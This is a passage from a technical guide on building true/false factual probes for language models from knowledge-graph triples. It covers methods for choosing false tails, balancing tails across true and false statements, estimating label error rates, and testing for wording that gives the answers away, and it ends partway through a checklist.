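HaluEval, a widely used dataset of correct and invented answers, contains pairs that ChatGPT generated. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) scored these pairs with a simple measure of how similar two texts' words are, without using any model's internal states. The measure reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC here is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen correct one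 in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The measure uses the reference answer, which a model judging a single statement wouldn't have, so 0.98 probably overstates how much the style of one statement reveals.

Length is a simpler cue that can be measured from a single answer. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), language models' wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and to vary more in length, and the same pattern held in HaluEval. Simple length statistics often detected errors as well as or better than far more complex methods. If the false statements in a factual probe tend to be longer than the true ones, a rule that labels long statements false will score above 50%.

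Controlling such cues is possible but takes work. Wu and Wei had the model Claude write both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair. They tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and had later pairs use those words on the other side, so that a word such as "never" would not reveal the label. They did not need to do this for their factual pairs, which were made from templates.

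### When the tail is the wrong side

For some relations, replacing the tail is riskier than replacing the head. This problem also arises when training systems to complete knowledge graphs, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy in their 2014 paper *Knowledge Graph Embedding by Translating on Hyperplanes*. Later authors call it Bernoulli sampling, after the mathematical name for tossing a weighted coin.

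For each relation, count the average number of tails per head (tph) and the average number of heads per tail (hpt). Then replace the head with probability

tph / (tph + hpt),

and otherwise replace the tail. The coin favours the side where each entity has fewer correct partners to collide with.

If the people in a graph have 1.1 citizenships on average and each country has 2,000 citizens, the probability of replacing the head in a citizenship triple is 1.1 / 2,001.1, or about one in 1,800, so the method almost always replaces the tail. For "has child", with the parent as head, if each parent has 2.4 listed children and each child has 1.2 listed parents, the probability of replacing the head is 2.4 / 3.6, or two thirds.

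For example, replacing Malia with Sasha in "Barack Obama has a child named Malia" leaves the statement true, and as with Portman's languages, the graph may not list every correct answer. A child has only two biological parents, so once the graph lists both, the statement is false with any other head.

Wang and colleagues sorted the 1,345 relations of FB15k, the subset of Freebase, by these counts and found that 24% were one-to-one, 29% many-to-one (like place of birth), 23% one-to-many and 24% many-to-many. So replacing the tail is riskier than replacing the head for nearly a quarter of the relations, and replacing either one is risky for another quarter. The coin can't help much with many-to-many relations, because a relation with about as many tails per head as heads per tail gets a probability near one half.

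Bernoulli sampling is still used for training. In *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, d'Amato, Diliso and colleagues (2025) compared eight software libraries and found that all eight offered plain random replacement and three offered Bernoulli sampling. The method suits training because the system has to learn to predict both heads and tails. In a factual probe, however, whenever the method replaced the head, the true and false statements would again have subjects that differ in familiarity.

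A test builder can also use the same counts to decide which way round to state a relation. "{head} has a child named {tail}" has an unsafe tail. "The father of {head} is {tail}", a template in Wu and Wei's dataset, expresses much the same family tie with the child as head. Its tail is single-valued, so the builder can replace it and keep the matched pair. Reversing the relation changes the subject of the question from a parent who may be famous to a child who often isn't, so the two versions may not be equally hard. If neither direction gives a safe tail, as with two people who have worked together, the relation is a poor choice for this kind of test.

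### What the new tail has to satisfy

The matched-pair argument assumes that the new tail is false of that head. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to interpret a triple that is missing from the graph. The closed world assumption treats it as false, while the open world assumption treats its truth as unknown. The paper's example is (Sarah, lives in, Germany), which is missing from its small sample graph. Tail replacement relies on the closed world assumption except for single-valued relations.

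The new tail also has to fit the relation. "Barack Obama was born in oxygen" is false, but a model can reject it without knowing anything about Obama. *An Interpretable Knowledge Transfer Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) describes this as a problem for training, because a system soon stops learning from false triples that contain the wrong kind of entity and are easy to tell from true ones. In a test, such triples raise a model's score without measuring what it knows about the head. Bernoulli sampling doesn't prevent this, because it only chooses which side to replace and still draws the new entity from the whole graph. For *AgentKGV* (2026), a system that checks facts in knowledge graphs, researchers chose each new tail from those already used with the same relation and excluded any triple already known to be true.

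Even a false tail of the right kind can be easier to accept or reject than the original. Suppose a model has no information about a person and has to judge whether they are a citizen of the United States or of Tuvalu. Its best guess would be to accept the United States and reject Tuvalu, because the United States has far more people. If the true tails in the test are usually the common ones, this guess scores above 50% without any knowledge of the individuals. It scores below 50% if the false tails are usually the common ones, and a model with patchy knowledge then looks worse than it is.

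If every tail of a relation appears equally often in true and in false statements, a rule that uses only the relation and the tail is right exactly half the time. How close a test comes to that balance depends on how the builder picks the replacement tails.

Balancing the tails does not remove clues that come from the head and tail together. Wu and Wei trained a classifier to label statements without seeing their partners, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85 for given names and 0.61 for "is a subclass of". They attribute both results to spelling, as in the Genichi Kawakami pair. Even if "Angelo" appeared equally often in true and false statements, the spelling of the head would still indicate the right name.

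## Choosing the replacement tail

Someone who knows that Barack Obama lived in Chicago for years could choose Chicago by hand as his false birthplace. But a test with thousands of triples needs a program to choose the replacement tails, and the program's selection rule largely determines how hard the test is and how many points a model can score without knowing the facts.

### Six methods applied to one triple

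Let E be the set of entities in the graph and T the set of its triples. The builder should always exclude every entity e for which (h, r, e) is in T, because the graph lists those tails as correct. The methods differ in which of the remaining entities they allow. The table applies each method to (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), with examples chosen for illustration.

| Method | Which entities e it allows | A possible false tail |
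|---|---|---|
| Any entity | Everything in E | Mona Lisa |
| Same type | Members of the class that the relation expects, or of the old tail's own class | Nebraska |
| Same relation | Every e with some triple (x, r, e) in T, each counted once | Ulm, Albert Einstein's birthplace |
| Most similar | The e whose name or embedding is closest to that of t | Guam |
| Linked to the head | Every e with a triple (h, r′, e) in T, where r′ is a different relation | Chicago, but also Michelle Obama |
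| Another subject's true tail | The tails of the other test triples for r, each used once | Jerusalem, Natalie Portman's birthplace |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or an entity, and similar things tend to get similar lists. d'Amato and colleagues define most of these methods similarly, for software that trains graph completion models. Their "same type" method has a broad and a narrow version. If the class is "place", the false tail could be Lake Baikal, but "US state" leaves only 49 candidates.

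"Same relation" and "another subject's true tail" both draw only from places where somebody in the graph was born, but they differ in how often they choose each place. "Same relation" counts each place once, so London is no more likely to be chosen than a hamlet with a single listed birth. With "another subject's true tail", London appears as often in the false statements as in the true ones.

Some methods leave very few candidates. In a subset of YAGO with 96,910 entities, d'Amato and colleagues found an average of 4,679 candidates per triple for "same relation", 1,125 for "same type" and only 7 for "linked to the head", across head and tail replacements. "Same type" had no candidates for 16% of triples, largely because the graph didn't record the types, and "linked to the head" had none for 11%. In a subset of DBpedia, "linked to the head" had none for 39%.

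When the pool of candidate tails runs out, training software commonly fills the gap with random entities. When building a test, it is better to drop the triple, because random entities would add easy items to a test meant to be hard, and readers couldn't tell from the final score.

### From the easiest tails to the hardest

In a 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues compared four ways to choose the replacement tail, using triples from YAGO. They tested the true-or-false questions on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. From easiest to hardest, the methods were random replacement, semantic similarity ("most similar" in the table), relation sharing ("same relation") and network proximity ("linked to the head").

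Their random method excludes every entity with any link to the head, not only the known correct tails. Their semantic similarity method draws a handful of entities the same way and keeps the one whose name is closest to the true tail's. So with both methods, only the true tail is linked to the head in the graph. A model that had learned which names belong together, but not how they are related, could answer every question correctly.

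This shortcut has affected other tests too. *Benchmarking Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) cites a 2018 argument by Syed and co-authors that, on most test sets for fact-checking programs, a program can do well by checking only whether the subject and object are connected and ignoring the relation.

Network proximity removes the shortcut, which probably explains much of its difficulty. It may also be hard because some of its supposedly false statements are true. Bai and colleagues' method picks any entity connected to the head, and they describe no step to remove other correct tails. YAGO also contains relations that nearly duplicate each other. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020), in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, found that 75% of the pairs joined by "is affiliated to" in the same YAGO subset were also joined by "plays for". If the graph lists a footballer's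 club only under "is affiliated to", the method can pick that club as a false tail for "plays for". The statement may well be true, and a model that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong. Bai and colleagues found no such cases in a small hand check.

Semantic similarity can also produce implausible wrong options. One of the multiple-choice questions that Bai and colleagues built with this method asks for the capital of French Polynesia. The options are Papeete, which is correct, two coastal towns in Greece and Montenegro, and Alberto Lattuada, an Italian film director. The method picks the most semantically similar name from a limited random sample without checking types, so it can select a person when the answer should be a town.

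Another question in the sample is which airport Los Angeles International is connected to. The answer key lists Guangzhou, and one of the supposedly wrong options is Honolulu, which airlines have served from Los Angeles for decades. The method found a very similar tail that was also a correct answer.

The most valuable false statements for training are those that people might reasonably believe, according to *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025). But *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) warns that training methods that favour highly ranked candidates are more likely to pick true facts by mistake. This risk is smallest for single-valued relations.

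### Right type and linked to the head

Bai and colleagues' four methods each change several things at once, so ranking them by difficulty doesn't show which property of a tail makes it hard to reject. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separated two of these properties. For each true triple, such as (John Lennon, place of death, New York City), they made six false ones, varying whether the new object was near the subject in the graph (at most five links away) and whether it shared a class or a relation with the old one. For example, Liverpool is near Lennon and is a city like New York, while the *Mona Lisa* is neither near him nor a city.

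A program then put each new object into the same yes-or-no question, such as "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" The table shows the share of false questions about art that the models correctly answered "no".

| New object | Average of ten models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the subject, same class | 69.8% | 87.4% |
| Near the subject, different class | 82.9% | 96.3% |
| Not near, same relation | 73.8% | 96.0% |
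| Not near, same class | 78.1% | 97.7% |
| Not near, different relation | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| Not near, different class | 87.9% | 98.8% |

On average, the object's class mattered more than its distance from the head. Among nearby objects, having the right class lowered the models' accuracy by 13 points, while among objects of the right class, being nearby lowered it by 8. GPT-4 was fooled less than 4% of the time by objects with only one of these properties, but almost 13% of the time by objects with both. A builder who wants items that are hard for a strong model should therefore choose a tail that is near the head and has the right class.

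These figures are better for comparing kinds of tail than for judging the models. Zhu and colleagues asked the false questions only when the model had answered "yes" to the true version, to check that it had learned the fact. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything also passes this check. Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a small open model, answered "no" to only 41% of the questions in the hardest group, so it was probably strongly biased toward answering "yes". All ten models are now old, and current ones would presumably reject more of the false questions in every row.

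### How far knowing the types can get a model

Suppose half the statements in a test are false, and 90% of the false ones have a tail of the wrong type, as in "Barack Obama was born in jazz". A model that knows people are born in places, and knows nothing about where any particular person was born, can answer "true" whenever the tail is a place. It accepts every true statement, so its hit rate H is 1. It also accepts the 10% of false statements that name a place, so its false-alarm rate F is 0.1. Its accuracy is

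1/2 + (H − F)/2 = 1/2 + (1 − 0.1)/2 = 95%.

If a share w of the false tails has the wrong type, the same rule scores (1 + w)/2.

A model that knows no birthplaces scores 95%, one that knows half of them and accepts any place for the rest scores 97.5%, and one that knows them all scores 100%. Knowledge of birthplaces, which the test should measure, therefore accounts for only five points of the score.

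When tails are replaced at random, a realistic figure for the share of replacements with an unsuitable type is 90%. In the YAGO subset that d'Amato and colleagues measured, an average of about 5% of entities had ever appeared in the right position for a given relation. Some of the others would also have a suitable type, such as a village that could be a birthplace although nobody in the graph was born there, but most wouldn't.

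Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a type-only rule, which ignores individual facts, as a baseline for graph completion models. They built a test of 28,364 triples from the models' own top-ranked guesses, and had people label those that simple rules couldn't settle. The three models they tried had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64, hardly better than the type-only rule's 0.61. Any language model's score on a factual probe should be compared with the same baseline, which is easy to run.

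### CoDEx and its hand-labelled false triples

A builder can avoid both tails that are too easy and tails that happen to be true by generating hard ones and having people check them. Safavi and Koutra did this for *CoDEx*, a set of test graphs taken from Wikidata. They trained five graph completion models and had each one rank the possible tails for a triple. They kept a candidate if a model ranked it in the top ten, it had the same type as the true tail, and the resulting triple was not in the graph. They then labelled all the remaining candidates by hand and took their false triples from those they judged false, more than 24,000 in all.

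The results are much more plausible than random replacements. One says that Frédéric Chopin's occupation was conductor, and another that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO. (It has a World Heritage Site but isn't a member state.)

Safavi and Koutra then tested the same five models on three kinds of false triple. When tails were drawn uniformly at random from all entities, the models classified 97% to 99% of triples correctly. When common tails were more likely to be drawn, accuracy was 92% or 93%. On the hand-labelled triples, it was 80% to 84%. Safavi and Koutra suspect that high scores on random negatives in earlier papers led researchers to think the task was almost solved and to stop using it.

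Random tails also made differences between the models harder to see. On the larger of the two graphs, the best and worst models were less than 1 point apart with random tails and about 3 points apart with hand-labelled ones.

Part of the drop from 97% to about 82% occurred because the same five models had proposed the hard tails. A test made from a model's own likely mistakes will be hard for that model, but may be easier for a different kind of model. In an extreme example, Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the replacement entity that a completion model scored highest, but required it to have a different type from the original so that the new triple would almost certainly be false. On a subset of YAGO, the accuracy of one model, DistMult, fell from 94.9% with random replacements to 45.5% with these. It could do worse than guessing because they had set its cut-off for "true" using random false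 triples. Many of these triples would probably be easy for a language model, which can reject a tail of the wrong type from the sentence alone.

I would recheck the *CoDEx* labels before reusing them in a factual probe. Under the labelling guidelines, annotators mark "guitarist" as a false occupation for somebody who plays the guitar but is mainly known for singing. They also mark a claim false if no reliable source supports it. Those rules may suit graph completion, but a language model that accepts "guitarist" for such a singer is right. Occupation is the most common relation in the medium-sized *CoDEx* graph.

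### When some tails are more common than others

Choosing tails of the right type still leaves a shortcut if true and false statements use the same tails in different proportions. For example, suppose the template "The original language of {head} is {tail}" is applied to 1,000 films, and the true tail is English for 600 of them. The builder draws each false tail with equal probability from a list of 50 languages, which is roughly what "same relation" does.

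A model can now answer "true" if the sentence ends in "English" and "false" otherwise, without reading the film's title. It gets 600 of the 1,000 true statements right. Only about one false statement in 50 ends in "English", so it also gets about 980 of the 1,000 false ones right, for an overall accuracy of about 79%. If the builder also never uses "English" as the false tail for an English-language film, the accuracy rises to just under 80%.

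Real relations can be even more lopsided. In FB15K-237, a widely used subset of Freebase, Safavi and Koutra found that 78% of the tails for a person's gender were "male". About 16% of its test triples had a relation in which a single head or tail entity accounted for at least half the cases, compared with 1.3% in the medium-sized *CoDEx* graph. A few lines of code can count how often each tail appears in each relation.

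Drawing false tails in proportion to how common they are only partly solves the problem. In the film example, the 600 English-language films can't receive "English" as a false tail, but about 242 of the other 400 will. A rule that marks a statement true only if its tail is "English" therefore still scores about 68%. Each tail needs to appear equally often in true and false statements, and random drawing doesn't guarantee that.

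### Shuffling the true tails

The simplest way to get matching numbers is to reuse the true tails. For each relation, the builder can proceed as follows:

1. List the test triples, one per head. Copy their tails into a second list and shuffle it.
2. Give each head the tail at its position in the shuffled list.
3. Look up the head and relation in the full graph. If the new tail is among the known correct ones, block the pairing.
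4. For each blocked pairing, look for another head that can exchange tails with it so that both new pairings pass step 3.
5. If no exchange works, drop the head along with its true and false statements.

For example, the true statements might give the birthplaces of Obama (Hawaii), Nicole Kidman (Hawaii), Portman (Jerusalem) and Einstein (Ulm). The shuffle could then assign Hawaii to Obama, Ulm to Kidman, Hawaii to Portman and Jerusalem to Einstein. Step 3 blocks Obama's pairing because it is true. Swapping tails with Kidman would give her Hawaii, which is also true, and swapping with Portman would change nothing because both have Hawaii. Swapping with Einstein gives Obama Jerusalem and Einstein Hawaii, which are both false. Hawaii then appears twice in the true statements and twice in the false ones.

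Each tail appears equally often in true and false statements, so a rule that looks only at the tail scores 50%. All the false tails also come from the tail position of the same relation, which removes most type errors.

Step 3 has to use the full graph, not just the triples in the test. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) describes the same precaution for training, where the program excludes every tail that appears with the same head and relation in any triple before it draws a false one. An exact match isn't enough for places. If the graph gives Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and somebody else's as Honolulu, the shuffle could produce "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", which is true but passes the check. The builder should also exclude any place that contains the true one or lies inside it.

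### The limit of shuffling

Shuffling can't serve every head if one tail is too common. Suppose a share p of n heads has the same true tail, and p is more than one half. Those pn heads all need a different tail, but the list contains only (1 − p)n different ones. So at most (1 − p)n of them can get a false tail. The other (1 − p)n heads can all take the common tail. The share of heads that the builder can serve is therefore at most

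(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 2(1 − p).

For the 1,000 films, p is 0.6 and the limit is 80%. The builder keeps all 400 films in other languages and 400 of the 600 in English, and drops the other 200. For gender in FB15K-237, p is 0.784, so the builder could keep only 43% of people. When the relation is single-valued and no tail covers more than half the heads, the exchanges in step 4 can always give every head a false tail.

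The drawback of dropping heads is that the test no longer represents the relation as it stands in the graph. English-language films fall from 60% of the sample to 50%. But keeping all 1,000 films would be worse, because at most 400 false statements could end in "English", against 600 true ones. A rule that accepts only statements ending in "English" would then score at least 60%, however the builder assigned the tails.

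Wu and Wei could place false tails for only 46% of the subjects in the relation they dropped. The formula gives about the same figure if 77% of the subjects share a single tail. However, Wu and Wei don't give the cause, and other filters could have produced the same shortfall.

A tail that suits the relation can still be absurd for a particular head. One of Wu and Wei's false statements says that HMCS *Windflower*, a Canadian warship, is operated by the Kentucky State Fair. The fair is a legitimate tail for "operated by" because it operates something in the graph, but a model can reject the statement without knowing anything about this ship. In another pair, the false party for the Indian politician A. Boovaraghamoorthy is the National Socialist German Workers' Party, which a model could rule out from the name alone.

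Shuffling tails within smaller groups prevents many absurd pairs. Ships can exchange operators only with other ships, and politicians can exchange parties only with politicians from the same country and period. However, a smaller group is more likely to have one tail that fills more than half of it, and then some heads have to be dropped. If 70 of 100 ships belong to the same navy, only 30 of them can swap with the other 30 ships, so only 60 ships can stay in the test. I'd group the heads by type first, look at a sample of the false statements, and divide further only the groups that still produce many absurd ones.

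### Which method suits which purpose

Shuffling tails among triples that share a relation and head type is the best default for a large test scored by a single accuracy figure. It needs no second model and little human work, and it stops models from gaining points by recognizing common tails. If a relation has too few triples to shuffle, the builder can draw tails of the same type instead, then check how well a rule based only on the tail would score.

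Linked tails are better for testing whether a model knows how two things are related or only that they are associated. The replacement must be the right type of entity, so that Obama's false birthplace is Chicago and not Michelle Obama, and linked tails are safest with single-valued relations. Many heads have no suitable link, so these items work well as a separate, harder set alongside the shuffled one. The two sets should be scored separately, because a combined average would depend on how many hard items the builder found.

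Tails picked by a model or by similarity suit a smaller test with a budget for human checking, especially if strong models already score close to 100% on shuffled tails. It is sensible to propose candidates with several models, none of them under test, so that the test isn't biased toward one model's mistakes.

Random entities are mainly useful for training, where a system needs easy examples as well as hard ones. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* mixes the two for this reason. In a factual probe, a few dozen random tails can help check the format. A current model that accepts "Barack Obama was born in jazz" has probably misread the instructions, so its other answers need checking before they are counted.

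## Checking the set before use

A finished set of statements can have two faults that can't be detected from a model's accuracy alone. Some labels may be wrong, mostly because a replacement tail happens to be correct, and this lowers the score of a model that judges the facts correctly. The wording may also give answers away, so that a program with no factual information can tell true statements from false ones, and this raises the score of a model that lacks the facts. If a set has both faults, their effects partly cancel and the score can look plausible.

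### When a missing triple is true

A tail that the graph doesn't list may still be correct, as with Natalie Portman's languages. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a small graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. Replacing Poland with France would produce a true statement labelled "false".

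The closed-world assumption treats every missing triple as false. This suits a company's database of its own employees but not an encyclopedia. The open-world assumption, which leaves the truth of missing triples unknown, is safer, but a builder who applied it strictly could not label any statement "false".

The local closed-world assumption lies between the open-world and closed-world assumptions. Under it, the graph's list of tails for a given head and relation is complete if it contains at least one tail. If the list is empty, the question stays open. Tail replacement always starts from a listed triple, so a builder who labels the altered statement "false" without further checks relies on this assumption. The assumption fails for Curie because the graph lists one of her citizenships and omits two.

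Bai and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for facts about the film-maker Mike Judge. Of its 19 statements, 9 matched triples in YAGO, and 8 of the other 10 proved correct when checked by hand. YAGO listed four of Judge's creations, including *King of the Hill*, but not *Beavis and Butt-Head*. Replacing *King of the Hill* with *Beavis and Butt-Head* would produce a true statement labelled "false", and looking it up in YAGO would not reveal the mistake.

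For single-valued relations, the local closed-world assumption is safe as long as the listed tail is correct. If the tails are places, the new tail must also neither contain the listed one nor lie inside it.

Some many-valued relations are also safe if the builder chooses the new tail carefully. Razniewski and colleagues define completeness for a particular query, such as "everyone who won the Nobel Prize in Physics". If the graph lists all the winners, the builder can safely label "Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics" as false, even if the graph omits some of Hawking's other awards. The builder can check for completeness by comparing the number of winners in the graph with a total given in a reliable text. This also works for members of the United Nations and other groups with an official list.

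Languages spoken, occupations and flight connections rarely have such a list, so each false statement about them needs its own check. A few relations are too vague for a true-or-false test, because even a check can't determine whether a statement is false. Albert Einstein played the violin, for example, but Razniewski and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate would also count as hobbies.

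### How researchers have labelled the doubtful cases

Arnaout and Razniewski's results give some idea of how often the local closed-world assumption fails. Their graph-based method takes facts about similar subjects and infers that a fact is false of the subject in question if the graph doesn't list it. An expert rated 75% of the resulting statements correct, 13% incorrect and 12% too ambiguous to judge. For people and other named entities, where the facts came from Wikidata, 86% were correct. Facts borrowed from similar subjects are more plausible than random ones, so these figures are more relevant to hard replacement tails than to easy ones.

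Pezeshkpour and colleagues objected in 2020 that standard tests of graph completion count unknown facts as false. In their own test of 28,364 triples, rules or people decided every label. They started from 1,000 YAGO triples and had two completion models propose the ten likeliest tails and the ten likeliest heads for each. Two rules settled the easy cases:

- If the relation allows only one tail, every tail except the original is false. The same goes for heads.
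- If the new entity has a different type from the original, the triple is false.

Paid online workers settled the rest by searching Wikipedia and Google. For "Carles Puyol plays for", the options included Barcelona, Real Madrid and the Catalonia national team. Three workers answered each question, and an option counted as true if at least two chose it. If only one did, as with Real Madrid, the researchers asked two workers to check it again, and it counted as true only if both accepted it.

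About one in ten triples, 2,976 in all, were labelled true. Some of these were already in YAGO, so the share was lower among the triples that YAGO lacked. To test the workers, the researchers mixed in 100 facts known to be true, and the workers confirmed 96. If they also missed 4% of the other true triples, about 120 of the 25,388 triples labelled "false" are true, an error rate of 0.5%.

For *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra checked their hand labels by asking two other people to judge 100 random candidates. Their labels matched the other judges' 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had chosen "true" and the other judge "false". These cases don't harm the negatives, because only triples that Safavi and Koutra judged false could become negatives. The harmful disagreements, where they chose "false" and the other judge chose "true", were about 2% of the candidates.

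### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose a share m of the statements labelled "false" are actually true, and the model accepts them as often as it accepts other true statements. With H as the hit rate and F as the real false-alarm rate, the measured false-alarm rate is

F′ = (1 − m)F + mH.

Take a model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, whose real accuracy is 90%. If 10% of the negatives are mislabelled, then

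F′ = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18,

and with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the measured accuracy is 1/2 + (0.90 − 0.18)/2 = 86%. Half of the model's apparent false alarms are correct answers.

Subtracting F′ from H gives a simple general rule:

H − F′ = (1 − m)(H − F).

The model's lead over guessing shrinks by the fraction m, from 40 points to 36 in the example. The drop is largest for a perfect model and zero for one that guesses.

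| Negatives that are actually true | Measured false-alarm rate (real rate 10%) | Measured accuracy (real accuracy 90%) | Highest score for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 89.2% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 14.0% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% |

An error rate of 2% is harmless for comparing weak models, but it distorts the results for strong ones. Suppose a model accepts 99% of true statements and 1% of false ones. If 2% of the statements labelled false are actually true, the model's measured false-alarm rate is about 3%, and two thirds of those "false alarms" are correct answers. Anyone who studied them to find the model's mistakes would mostly find errors in the test.

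The assumption that the model accepts mislabelled statements at its usual rate is probably a little pessimistic. Facts missing from a graph tend to be obscure, so the model may wrongly reject some of them and be marked correct.

Wrong labels among the positives also reduce the lead. If a share w of the positives are false, for instance because they are out of date, the lead is multiplied by 1 − m − w.

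### How many statements to check by hand

Bai and colleagues checked 20 negatives for each of their four ways of choosing tails and found no errors, but samples this small can miss a substantial error rate. If a share p of the negatives is mislabelled, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 14% and n = 20, that probability is about 5%, so a clean sample of 20 rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If 14% of the negatives were mislabelled, a perfect model would score 93% on a test where half the items are negatives.

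They also ran some negatives through Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot. It classified each one as either contrary to the facts or lacking supporting information. The second result doesn't help, because the label was already doubtful for lack of supporting information.

Bai and colleagues chose the tails for their main true-or-false set by the same method they used for the multiple-choice question in which Honolulu, a correct answer, is marked wrong. If that set included a statement that the Los Angeles and Honolulu airports are connected, it would be labeled "false". They printed four such multiple-choice questions with 12 supposedly wrong options in all, and one error in 12 is too little to estimate an error rate from.

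To show that the error rate is below p with 95% confidence, a builder who finds no errors needs a sample of at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p. Finding an error or two raises the number.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The builder has to fix the sample size in advance, because checking items until the results look good tends to understate the error rate. If a planned sample of 299 contains one error, the result supports an upper limit of about 1.6% on the error rate, not 1%.

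A sample from the whole set can also miss a single relation with many wrong labels. A sample of 299 statements spread over 37 relations includes only about eight per relation. A relation that supplies 3% of the negatives could have a third of its labels wrong while the overall error rate stayed at 1%. The builder should therefore focus most of the checking on many-valued relations and draw a separate sample for each one worth keeping.

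Checkers need a third option, "unclear", so that they don't mark a statement false just because they found nothing about it. The builder can then drop the unclear statements. It also helps to hide the labels and mix in some known true statements, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did, to measure how often the checkers miss a true fact.

Other checks can find errors with less work, although they can't show how many remain. The builder can look up every triple labeled false in a second graph, or in a newer copy of the same one, since volunteers may have added the missing fact. Several strong models can also judge the statements labeled false, and a person can then look up those that every model accepts as true. A person has to decide which ones to delete, because deleting them all would remove false statements that the models wrongly accepted along with the mislabeled ones, and so raise the models'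 scores.

### Testing the wording

To look for giveaway wording, the builder trains a simple text classifier on part of the set to predict the labels, then tests it on the rest. The classifier must start with no information about the facts, so logistic regression on word counts is a better choice than a pretrained language model, which might predict the labels using facts from its training, such as where Barack Obama was born.

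Wu and Wei ran such a test on 14 publicly available safety datasets, whose labels mark things like harmful requests. Their classifier counted single words and two-word phrases, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 (guessing would give 0.5). On some of these datasets, then, word and phrase counts are enough to predict nearly every label.

For a factual probe, the builder should run the test with three kinds of input, because each can reveal a different fault.

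One check is to train a classifier on the relation and tail without the head. A score above chance means that some tails appear more often in true statements than in false ones. If the builder has balanced the tails exactly, the score may fall slightly below 50%. This happens because a tail that appears mostly in true statements in the training part must appear mostly in false ones in the rest, so the classifier tends to predict the wrong label. Counting how often each tail appears in true and false statements across the whole set avoids this problem.

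The classifier's input is the word counts for the whole statement, without word order. The two statements in a matched pair differ only in their tails, so a classifier that adds up a weight for each word can separate them only by the words in those tails. It could learn a pattern such as false statements ending in "Korean language" where true ones end in just "Hindi", but it can't detect that a tail resembles its head.

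In the single-statement version, the classifier reads each full statement without its partner and can compare the head with the tail. Useful inputs are the statement's length, short runs of letters, and the number of letters the head and tail share. This version is the most likely to find clues from spelling.

The data split matters as much as the input. Both statements in a pair have to go in the training set or both in the test set. For the last two tests, the builder should also hold out whole relations, for example by training on birthplaces and employers and testing on record labels. The classifier then can't succeed by remembering which tails were common in a relation, so a high score suggests a general pattern in the wording, such as longer tails in false statements.

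Some clues appear in only one relation, so a classifier trained on other relations may never learn them. A second run should therefore train and test within each relation, keeping all statements about the same head entity on the same side of the train-test split.

A score of 0.53 could reflect a weak clue or noise. To find out, the builder can pick pairs at random, swap the two labels in each, retrain the classifier, and repeat this a hundred times. If the real score is higher than nearly all the scores with swapped labels, the clue is probably real.

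A small set can pass a wording test just because it is small. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested claims about grammar from research articles, along with false versions written by language models and reviewed by people. Their best simple classifier, logistic regression on word counts, labelled 51.2% of the claims correctly, and they concluded that surface cues did not drive GPT-5.2's answers on the full set.

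The result is encouraging, but the classifiers had only 88 statements for training and testing. With so few, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a cue that allowed 60% accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 statements, which are easy to generate from triples and templates. The claims were also free-form sentences about syntax, so the study is weak evidence about statements made by swapping the tails of triples.

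### Why names give the answer away

Wu and Wei's single-statement classifier could reach its AUROC of 0.85 on given names because a person's full name usually contains their given name. Their shared-word filter removes obvious cases, such as when "Bruce" appears in both names, but it leaves in people like Genichi Kawakami, whose given name in Wikidata differs slightly from the one in their full name.

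Another of their examples concerns the writer Dorothy Canfield Fisher. The correct given name in the data is "Dorothea" and the false one is "Chris". "Dorothea" shares its first six letters with "Dorothy", while "Chris" doesn't resemble any part of her full name. Someone who had never heard of her would choose correctly, and so would a program that counts matching letters.

After filtering, a test for repeated words therefore can't detect the clue, but anything that can compare spellings can still use most of it. Family names, which Truth also includes, need the same check.

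The classifier reached 0.61 for "subclass of", where the clue is that the names of narrow categories often contain the names of broader ones. A shared-word filter would remove the pair "racing bicycle" and "bicycle" but keep "motorboat" and "boat". The clue is probably weaker here because many categories have names unrelated to their parent's.

When the answer is spelled like the subject's name, a language model may answer correctly by using the spelling rather than recalling a fact. The simplest remedy is to leave given names out of a factual probe. For "subclass of", the builder can drop pairs whose true tail is spelled much more like the head than the false tail is, then run the classifier again.

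### A checklist, and what to do when a check fails

| Check | Result to aim for | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every false triple in the full graph and in a newer copy | No matches | Choose another tail, or drop the pair |
| Decide whether missing triples can count as false for each relation | Single-valued relation, or a complete list for the new tail | Label every negative by hand, or drop the relation |
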